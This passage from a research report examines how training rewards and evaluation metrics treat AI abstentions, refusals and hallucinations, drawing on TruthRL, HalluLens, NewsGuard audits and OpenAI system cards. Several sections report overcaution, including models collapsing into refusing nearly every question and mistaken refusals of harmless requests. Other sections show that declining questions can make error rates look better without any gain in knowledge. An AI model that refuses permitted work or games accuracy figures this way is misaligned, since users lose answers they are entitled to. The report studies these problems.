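The combined reward produced a more convincing gain. The DeepSeek model still wrote 17.3 factual sentences per response, and 49.9% of its responses were fully supported. At its original error rate, only about 24% of responses with that many factual sentences would have been. Its coverage also rose. Qwen improved less, but its share of fully supported responses also rose, even though it wrote more.

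Rewarding coverage alone causes the opposite problem, as the table shows. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) added a reward for precision to training that had rewarded only coverage. Responses became much shorter but covered about as much, and their win rate against the original model on HealthBench rose from 22.1% to 74.1%.

### Credit for abstaining

For short questions, the reward for "I don't know" can differ from the reward for a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the score for abstaining. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. The table shows the model's results on CRAG's test questions, with the share of right answers calculated from the published scores where necessary.

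| Credit for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% confidence | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% confidence | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Neutral credit did best on the study's "truthfulness" score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. This is unsurprising, because the neutral reward uses the same weights. Positive credit led to 3.6 points fewer wrong answers than neutral credit, but also 6.1 points fewer right ones. It is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a right answer is good.

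The model trained with neutral credit gave half as many wrong answers as the model trained only for accuracy (second row), and its share of right answers was less than 4 points lower.

Accuracy did not always improve over the untrained model, however. Wei and colleagues tested two models on four datasets, with and without retrieved documents. Average hallucination rates fell by 32 to 49 points for both models in both settings, but average accuracy rose only for Llama with documents, from 37.7% to 44.4%. It fell by about 1 point for Llama without documents and for Qwen2.5-7B with them, and by 4 points for Qwen without them. In those three cases, hallucinations fell only because the models answered fewer questions.

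Changing the credit for abstaining doesn't always give developers fine control over how often a model abstains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports training separate models with TruthRL, using abstention credits from −1 to 0. Models trained with a credit of −1 answered nearly every question. At −0.9, a model should decline only if it is less than 5% sure of its answer, yet the share of questions answered dropped sharply. Higher credits made little further difference.

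### A larger penalty for errors

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) scored abstentions as zero and varied the penalty for errors, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their first experiment used logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Trained with no penalty, a small Qwen model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Trained with a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

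They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard math problems. The share of correct answers at *L* = 10 is calculated from the other figures.

| Penalty in training (*L*) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers by 5 points and right answers by only 1 point. Raising the penalty to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 3.5 points but right answers by almost 25, or about seven right answers lost for each additional error avoided. Someone who considers an error ten times as bad as a right answer is good should still accept that trade, but most people asking for help with mathematics probably would not.

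No single model was best at every penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt, but the model adjusted only weakly.

### When a model stops answering

Some training runs end with a model that declines to answer almost every question. On the logic puzzles, this happened at a penalty of 20. At a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, but later abstained on only about 10% of them.

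Even a small reward for declining can lead to such a collapse. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a search assistant that declined 99.9% of questions after training with a reward of 0.05 for declining. Amatya and colleagues had the same problem with a method called KnowRL. Four of their training runs ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%. A fifth run, with a preliminary stage of supervised training and a lower learning rate, had a refusal rate of about 0.2%.

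*KARL* (2026) explains why a model may get stuck abstaining. The usual training method compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions get higher rewards, so the model learns to abstain more. Once every answer in the group is an abstention, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

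### Does abstention carry over?

The model trained with neutral credit on CRAG also made fewer errors on three other sets of factual questions. On grade-school mathematics, which was not part of its training, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. But a model trained to imitate "I don't know" replies to CRAG questions it couldn't answer abstained on 91.3% of the same mathematics problems and got only 2.4% right.

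Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar trade-off between errors and abstentions when they trained a model on one set of medical questions and tested it on another. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports better abstention on a dataset not used in training, with almost no change in accuracy on answerable questions.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports a more mixed result for a system that decides which of a model's answers to show. When the system had learned its probabilities from one dataset, it still ranked answers on another (NQ) better than before, but it scored below zero there, and showing no answers would have scored zero. On unfamiliar questions, the learned probabilities may therefore help identify the more doubtful answers but still be inaccurate about how doubtful they are.

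Training a model on long answers can make it abstain more on one short-answer benchmark and less on another. In Amatya and colleagues' rerun of Meta's method, abstention rose from 11% to 37% on TruthfulQA but fell from 81% to 41% on SimpleQA. As a result, the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly rose from about 15% to 53%. The initial supervised stage alone had almost the same effect, so the factuality reward was probably not the cause.

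Caution can also carry over to tasks where it isn't wanted. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the DeepSeek model only for supported responses, its success rate on an unrelated checklist test fell from 6.4% to 1.7%. It also won fewer comparisons in creative writing, which often calls for unsupported statements.

### Fewer errors and fewer correct answers

Wei and colleagues also trained a model with a simple rule-based grader instead of a language-model grader. Its hallucination rate on CRAG was 3.6%, compared with 19.4% for their main model. But its truthfulness score was −3.6, which means that it answered essentially no questions correctly, while the main model answered 56.6% correctly. Reporting only the hallucination rates would make the useless model look better.

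KnowRL's published accuracy figure can hide the same change because it leaves out refusals. Its reported accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.92% to 4.56%, and Amatya and colleagues found a similar rise when they tested the released model on 500 questions. The counts below are derived from their results.

| | Attempted | Right | Wrong | Accuracy among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 449 | 9 | 440 | 2.00% |
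| After training | 35 | 2 | 33 | 5.71% |

The trained model gave 407 fewer wrong answers and only seven fewer right ones, which most users would consider an improvement. Its accuracy nearly tripled, but there was no sign that it had gained knowledge.

Only FAITH, which trains mainly on questions with very short answers, produced almost no text on tasks that called for long answers. Its biographies averaged three words. They had the highest precision of any method, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but contained only 0.4 supported claims each, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. On a second set of prompts, most of its responses contained no claims at all. Its precision there was 10.1% if those responses counted as zero and 78.1% if they were left out.

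## Refusals and non-answers in evaluations of deployed assistants

A deployed assistant can fail to answer for more reasons than a model in a training experiment, because it follows safety rules, may depend on a search tool, and runs on servers that sometimes go down. An evaluator who labels all of these cases "not attempted" can't tell whether the developer should fix the safety rules, the model's knowledge or the servers.

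### Six kinds of non-answer

How to score a non-answer depends on whether the question can be answered. A question can be unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, because a detail is missing, or because it assumes something false. The examples in this table are invented.

| Non-answer | Example | If the question is answerable | If it is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | Declines to explain how to make a nerve agent | Correct if the policy applies; report it outside the factual score | Same |
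| Mistaken refusal | Declines to explain how to kill a frozen computer program | Failure, but no false claim | Failure, because the user doesn't learn why there is no answer |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | Missed answer, but no false claim | Correct, though an explanation would help more |
| Request for clarification | "Which Springfield do you mean?" | Missed answer if the question was already clear | Correct if a detail is missing, but not enough if a premise is false |
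| Statement of a missing tool | "I can't search the web right now" | Missed answer if true, false claim if the tool works | Acceptable if true, though the user may wrongly expect a search to help |
| Technical failure | The request times out | Try again, and report a service failure if it persists | Same |

A reply that corrects a false premise doesn't belong in the table, because it is an answer.

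Evaluators sometimes want a non-answer. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to mention that it was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. Scoring every non-answer as a failure would penalize the more honest model on this test.

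### Testing both kinds of question

HalluLens includes answerable and unanswerable questions. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short answerable questions from Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training. If a model doesn't answer one of these, they call it a false refusal. The unanswerable questions are about things that don't exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. They measured how often a model treated these things as real, which they call the false acceptance rate.

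The table gives results for five models from 2024. The third and fourth columns of figures are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | False refusals | Wrong among answered | Wrong among all | Wrong or unanswered | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 68.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 24.4% | 81.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 40.1% | 60.2% | 40.8% |
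| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 47.4% | 42.3% |

A model that declined every question would have a false acceptance rate of 0% and a false refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other. Models that rarely declined answerable questions also tended to accept more invented names. But how often a model declines doesn't fully explain the results. Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3 Sonnet declined almost the same share of answerable questions, yet Llama gave half as many wrong answers and accepted far fewer invented names.

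The false acceptance rate also depends on how the evaluator invents the names. GPT-4o accepted 66% of names that Bang and colleagues made by recombining real names of species and medicines, but only 19% of names of invented businesses, events and products.

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and some about real but little-known ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to make up details about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure painting, which makes it more likely to guess. An evaluation that tests abstention only with invented names could therefore make an assistant look more cautious than it is.

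HalluLens also combines two kinds of non-answer. Its grader, a language model, records a refusal when the tested model lacks knowledge, lacks access to information or is uncertain, so "I don't know" and "I can't look that up" both count as refusals. Bang and colleagues found that the grader was right about refusals 96.7% of the time. That accuracy is enough to show that Llama-3.1-405B declined often, but GPT-4o's false refusal rate of 4.1% is hardly larger than the grader's 3.3% error rate.

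Questions can be unanswerable for reasons other than invented names. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective interpretations and outdated information. They counted any response without a definite answer as abstention. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones, and training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states partly reflect that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't state this.

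This may not hold for newer models. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning turned on, especially on questions about obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern.

The right response differs between AbstentionBench's categories. If a question lacks a necessary detail, the assistant should ask for it. If the question is subjective, the assistant can describe the main views. A bare "I don't know" avoids a false claim in both cases, but it shouldn't get full credit. Whether an assistant can answer a question about current events depends on its tools. An assistant with a working search tool should look up the answer, while one without web access should warn that its information may be out of date. Evaluators therefore need to label questions as answerable or unanswerable for a particular set of tools.

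### Missing answers as missing data

Suppose assistants A and B receive the same 100 answerable questions. A answers 95 and gets 19 wrong. B answers 60 and gets 6 wrong.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 54 |
| Wrong | 19 | 6 |
| Unanswered | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong among answered | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong among all | 19% | 6% |
| Wrong or unanswered | 24% | 46% |

B has a lower error rate among answered questions and among all questions, but a higher share of questions answered wrongly or not at all. The first rate excludes unanswered questions, the second counts them the same as correct answers, and the third counts them the same as errors. Someone who can easily look elsewhere for an answer might care most about the second rate. A company that has to pay a person to handle every unanswered question might care more about the third.

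An evaluator who wants to find out which assistant knows more can treat the unanswered questions as missing data and ask how many errors each assistant would have made if it had answered them all. B would have made between 6 and 46 errors, depending on how many of its 40 skipped questions it got wrong. A would have made between 19 and 24. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which assistant knows more.

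B's 10% error rate would apply to all 100 questions only if the 40 it skipped were no harder for it than the rest, which is unlikely if B abstains when it is unsure. If both models answered the questions they had skipped and A got one of its five wrong, B would make more errors than A overall if it got more than 14 of its 40 (35%) wrong. This could easily happen, since GPT-5-mini in the earlier experiment got only about one in ten right when told to guess on questions it had been declining.

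HalluLens gives more direct evidence of selection. Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten difficulty levels, using the links between pages to estimate how often a subject would appear in training data. Models tended to decline more of the harder questions. Llama-3.1-405B's error rate on the questions it answered stayed fairly steady across the levels, as one would expect if it was skipping those it was likely to get wrong.

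One remedy is to also compare A and B on the questions both answered. Suppose A answered all 60 questions that B answered, plus 35 others. The table shows two ways A's 19 errors could be divided between these two groups of questions.

| | 60 questions both answered | 35 questions only A answered |
|---|---|---|
| B's errors | 6 (10%) | – |
| A's errors, first possibility | 5 (8%) | 14 (40%) |
| A's errors, second possibility | 12 (20%) | 7 (20%) |

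The original totals are the same in both cases. In the first, A is slightly more accurate than B on the shared questions, and its overall error rate is higher because it attempted difficult questions that B skipped. In the second, B is more accurate on the shared questions.

This comparison still favors B somewhat, because it includes only questions that B was confident enough to answer. If the two assistants had equal knowledge, but of different subjects, B would tend to score higher on these questions. The evaluator can check for this by having both assistants guess on every question they skipped.

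Scoring models only on the questions they all answered can also leave too few questions when there are many models. If 20 models each decline a different random 10% of the questions, only about 12% of the questions have an answer from every model. Comparing the models in pairs keeps more of the data.

### How benchmarks count non-answers

Vectara, an AI company, runs a leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarize documents. It lists each model's hallucination rate and its answer rate, which is the share of documents the model summarized. Readers can use these two rates to calculate results over all the documents, including those the model didn't summarize. For example, a model with a hallucination rate of 5% and an answer rate of 80% gives a faulty summary for 4% of the documents, and either a faulty summary or none for 24%.

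FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that uses supplied documents, counts both invented facts and evasive answers as failures in a single score. Graders first mark a response ineligible if it doesn't adequately address the request. An ineligible response counts as a failure even if the document supports every statement in it, so a model can't improve its score with true but evasive answers. But the combined score doesn't show whether a model failed because it invented facts or because it avoided the question, so the share of ineligible responses should be reported separately.

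HalluHard is closer to how people use assistants because it tests conversations. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding. A language model playing the user writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, and every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text. For each subject except coding, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per response, reading the cited sources in full where possible.

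Statements of uncertainty mostly don't count toward this score. The instructions for extracting claims exclude them, and the grader marks any that remain as "not hallucinated". The grader also uses this label when a technical problem stops it from opening a source. Fan and colleagues define the hallucination rate as a share of "extracted and verifiable claims", which should exclude both kinds of claim. If any stayed in the denominator, they would lower the rate.

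The number of claims checked roughly indicates how much each model said. On legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 supplied 1,184 claims at low reasoning effort and 1,454 at high effort, out of a possible 1,500. Its hallucination rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%, but the number of false claims rose from about 547 to 651. Some claims may be missing at low effort because the model abstained and others because its answers were short, but the count doesn't show how many fall into each group.

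Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims makes models comparable even if some write less. Sampling stops long responses from dominating the average, but models that state only what is certain still have an advantage. In the twenty-fact example, five random claims from the long answer would have an average precision of 77.5%, against 95% for the five-claim answer.

The conversations also make it harder to match questions between models. Every model gets the same opening question, but the follow-ups depend on its replies. If one model abstains and another gives a detailed answer, the simulated user will probably ask them different things next. Only the first turn reliably compares models on the same questions. Later turns still matter, because hallucination rates rose over the conversation in every subject except coding. Across the seven models that Fan and colleagues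 checked on research questions, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later.

The lowest average hallucination rate on HalluHard was 30.2%, for Opus 4.5 with web search. That figure averages three per-claim rates with a per-response rate for coding, where one invented function or package makes the whole response count as hallucinated. With search, Opus 4.5's rate fell from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions but rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on coding.

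### Audits of news answers

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, their non-response rate fell from 31% to zero. The last three rows of the table are calculated from these figures, assuming that the chatbots debunked the claim in all remaining responses.

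| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not respond | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False among answered | 26% | 35% |
| False or unanswered | 49% | 35% |

The chatbots gave users more false information, but they also debunked more false claims. Among the prompts they answered, the share with a false claim rose by about a third instead of doubling. If non-responses count as failures, the chatbots improved. NewsGuard (2025) counted them that way in a report on its June 2025 audit, which gave a 40% "fail rate" that combined false claims and non-responses.

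A summary of an earlier NewsGuard audit counts refusals as responses without misinformation. The summary, Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, reports that 389 of 570 responses (68%) contained no misinformation, but 144 of those were refusals. The chatbots debunked the false claim in only the other 245, or 43% of all responses.

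NewsGuard attributes the rise in false claims to a trade-off in which chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer. The totals fit this explanation. If responses to the other prompts had stayed the same, the chatbots would have repeated the false claim in about 17 of every 31 prompts they had previously declined (55%), which suggests that those prompts were harder than average. However, NewsGuard tests claims in the news at the time, so the prompts differed between the two years.

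Perplexity doesn't fit this pattern. The Decoder reports that it debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of those tested a year later. It had no non-responses to begin with, so its decline must have another cause, such as worse search results or more difficult claims.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a January 2026 rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims. That is lower than the earlier 35%, but without the non-response rate, readers can't tell whether the chatbots debunked more claims or declined more prompts. With only ten claims, the choice of claims could also account for much of the change.

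In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) explains that a chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false narrative in any way, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often, but missing information counts differently under the two standards. A search engine passes with one accurate link, and apparently wouldn't fail if it returned no relevant links at all. A chatbot that says nothing useful about the narrative could fail for not challenging it.

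Non-answers matter much less in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and found a significant problem in 45% of 2,709 responses to a common set of questions. The assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions asked in total, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study.

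The 45% rate of significant problems excludes refusals, responses the broadcasters failed to generate, and responses that nobody reviewed. These make up 51 of a possible 2,760 responses. If all 51 had contained a significant problem, the rate would be 46%, and if none had, it would be 44%. A companion toolkit from BBC/EBU lists refusing legitimate news questions as an error, but counting the refusals as errors would hardly change the rate.

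The question mix and the definition of a problem matter more here. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The overall 45% includes sourcing problems, such as giving no source at all, so it is not a hallucination rate. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of responses, while accuracy problems affected 20%. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although the answers date from May and June 2025.

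A newer audit by Forum AI, an AI evaluation company, used more than 3,100 questions. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also said that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain errors. Length could explain some of that, since a polished answer with many citations probably contains more claims.

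### OpenAI's three prompt sets

Developers can test their assistants on real conversations, which outside auditors usually can't see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes three sets of prompts for measuring hallucinations, which OpenAI reused in August for updated versions of GPT-5.6. The factuality-heavy set represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The user-flagged set comes from conversations in which users reported factual errors by earlier models. The high-stakes set contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

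For each set of prompts, a language model with web access looks for errors in the responses, and OpenAI reports error rates per claim and per response. The two rates can change by very different amounts, as they did for GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that the results don't show how often ChatGPT hallucinates in ordinary use, because it chose prompts that were especially likely to produce errors.

The user-flagged set can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI selected those conversations because earlier models had made mistakes in them. Some of those mistakes would have been specific to one model, or even one attempt, so a new model would avoid some of them without being more accurate overall. The factuality-heavy set has less of this problem because OpenAI didn't choose it for past failures in the same way.

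In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were over 60% lower on high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the other two.

OpenAI doesn't say, in its discussion of these results, how often each model abstained or how long its answers were. More abstention or shorter answers would lower the per-response error rate. In the same document, OpenAI reports that Sol's HealthBench answers were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If Sol's answers to the hallucination prompts were also 21% shorter, and the number of claims fell in proportion, the expected number of errors would drop by 21% with no change in accuracy. That would explain only part of a 60% reduction. On the version of HealthBench for clinicians, Sol's answers were 4% longer, so length on one set of prompts is a poor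 guide to length on another.

OpenAI ran its safety evaluations for the August models at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use ChatGPT that way, and its capability tests at the highest. It doesn't specify a setting in its description of the hallucination tests. The setting could make a real difference, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on user-flagged conversations was especially large at very low reasoning settings.

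The OpenAI card for Astra reports several kinds of non-answer, but from separate tests. One covers refusals of harmless requests, another the missing search tool, and a third errors in user-flagged conversations. OpenAI reports answer length for the health tests. Because the prompts differ, a reader can't combine these results to find out how often Astra answered the user-flagged prompts or how long its answers were. Astra's HealthBench answers were almost exactly as long as Sol's (1,760 characters versus 1,764), which is weak evidence that brevity didn't cause the improvement. Answer lengths and non-answer counts for the user-flagged prompts would be much stronger evidence, and OpenAI already has the responses it needs to calculate them.

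### What to report

An evaluator could publish the following items with any hallucination rate for a deployed assistant. They should all come from the same set of responses.

| Item | What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Question mix | Where the questions came from, how the evaluator chose them, and how many are unanswerable | Questions chosen for past failures exaggerate both error rates and progress |
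| Settings and tools | Model version, date, reasoning setting, system instructions, and whether search was available and working | Search can turn an unanswerable question into an answerable one |
| Length | Average and spread of visible answer length, with unadjusted scores beside any length-adjusted ones | A shorter answer can contain fewer errors without being more accurate |
| Claims per response | Average numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and the number of responses with no claims | Readers need these counts to compare the two error rates |
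| Error rates | Per-claim and per-response rates, with the treatment of non-answers stated for each | A model can improve a lot on one and hardly at all on the other |
| Non-answers | A separate count for each of the six kinds, split by answerable and unanswerable questions | "I don't know" and a server failure need different remedies |
| Shared questions | Error rates on the questions that both assistants answered, and the number of such questions | One assistant may have skipped the difficult questions |
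| Grader agreement | Agreement with people on errors and on non-answers, including separate figures for long and hedged answers | A grader's mistakes can be as common as the errors or refusals it counts |
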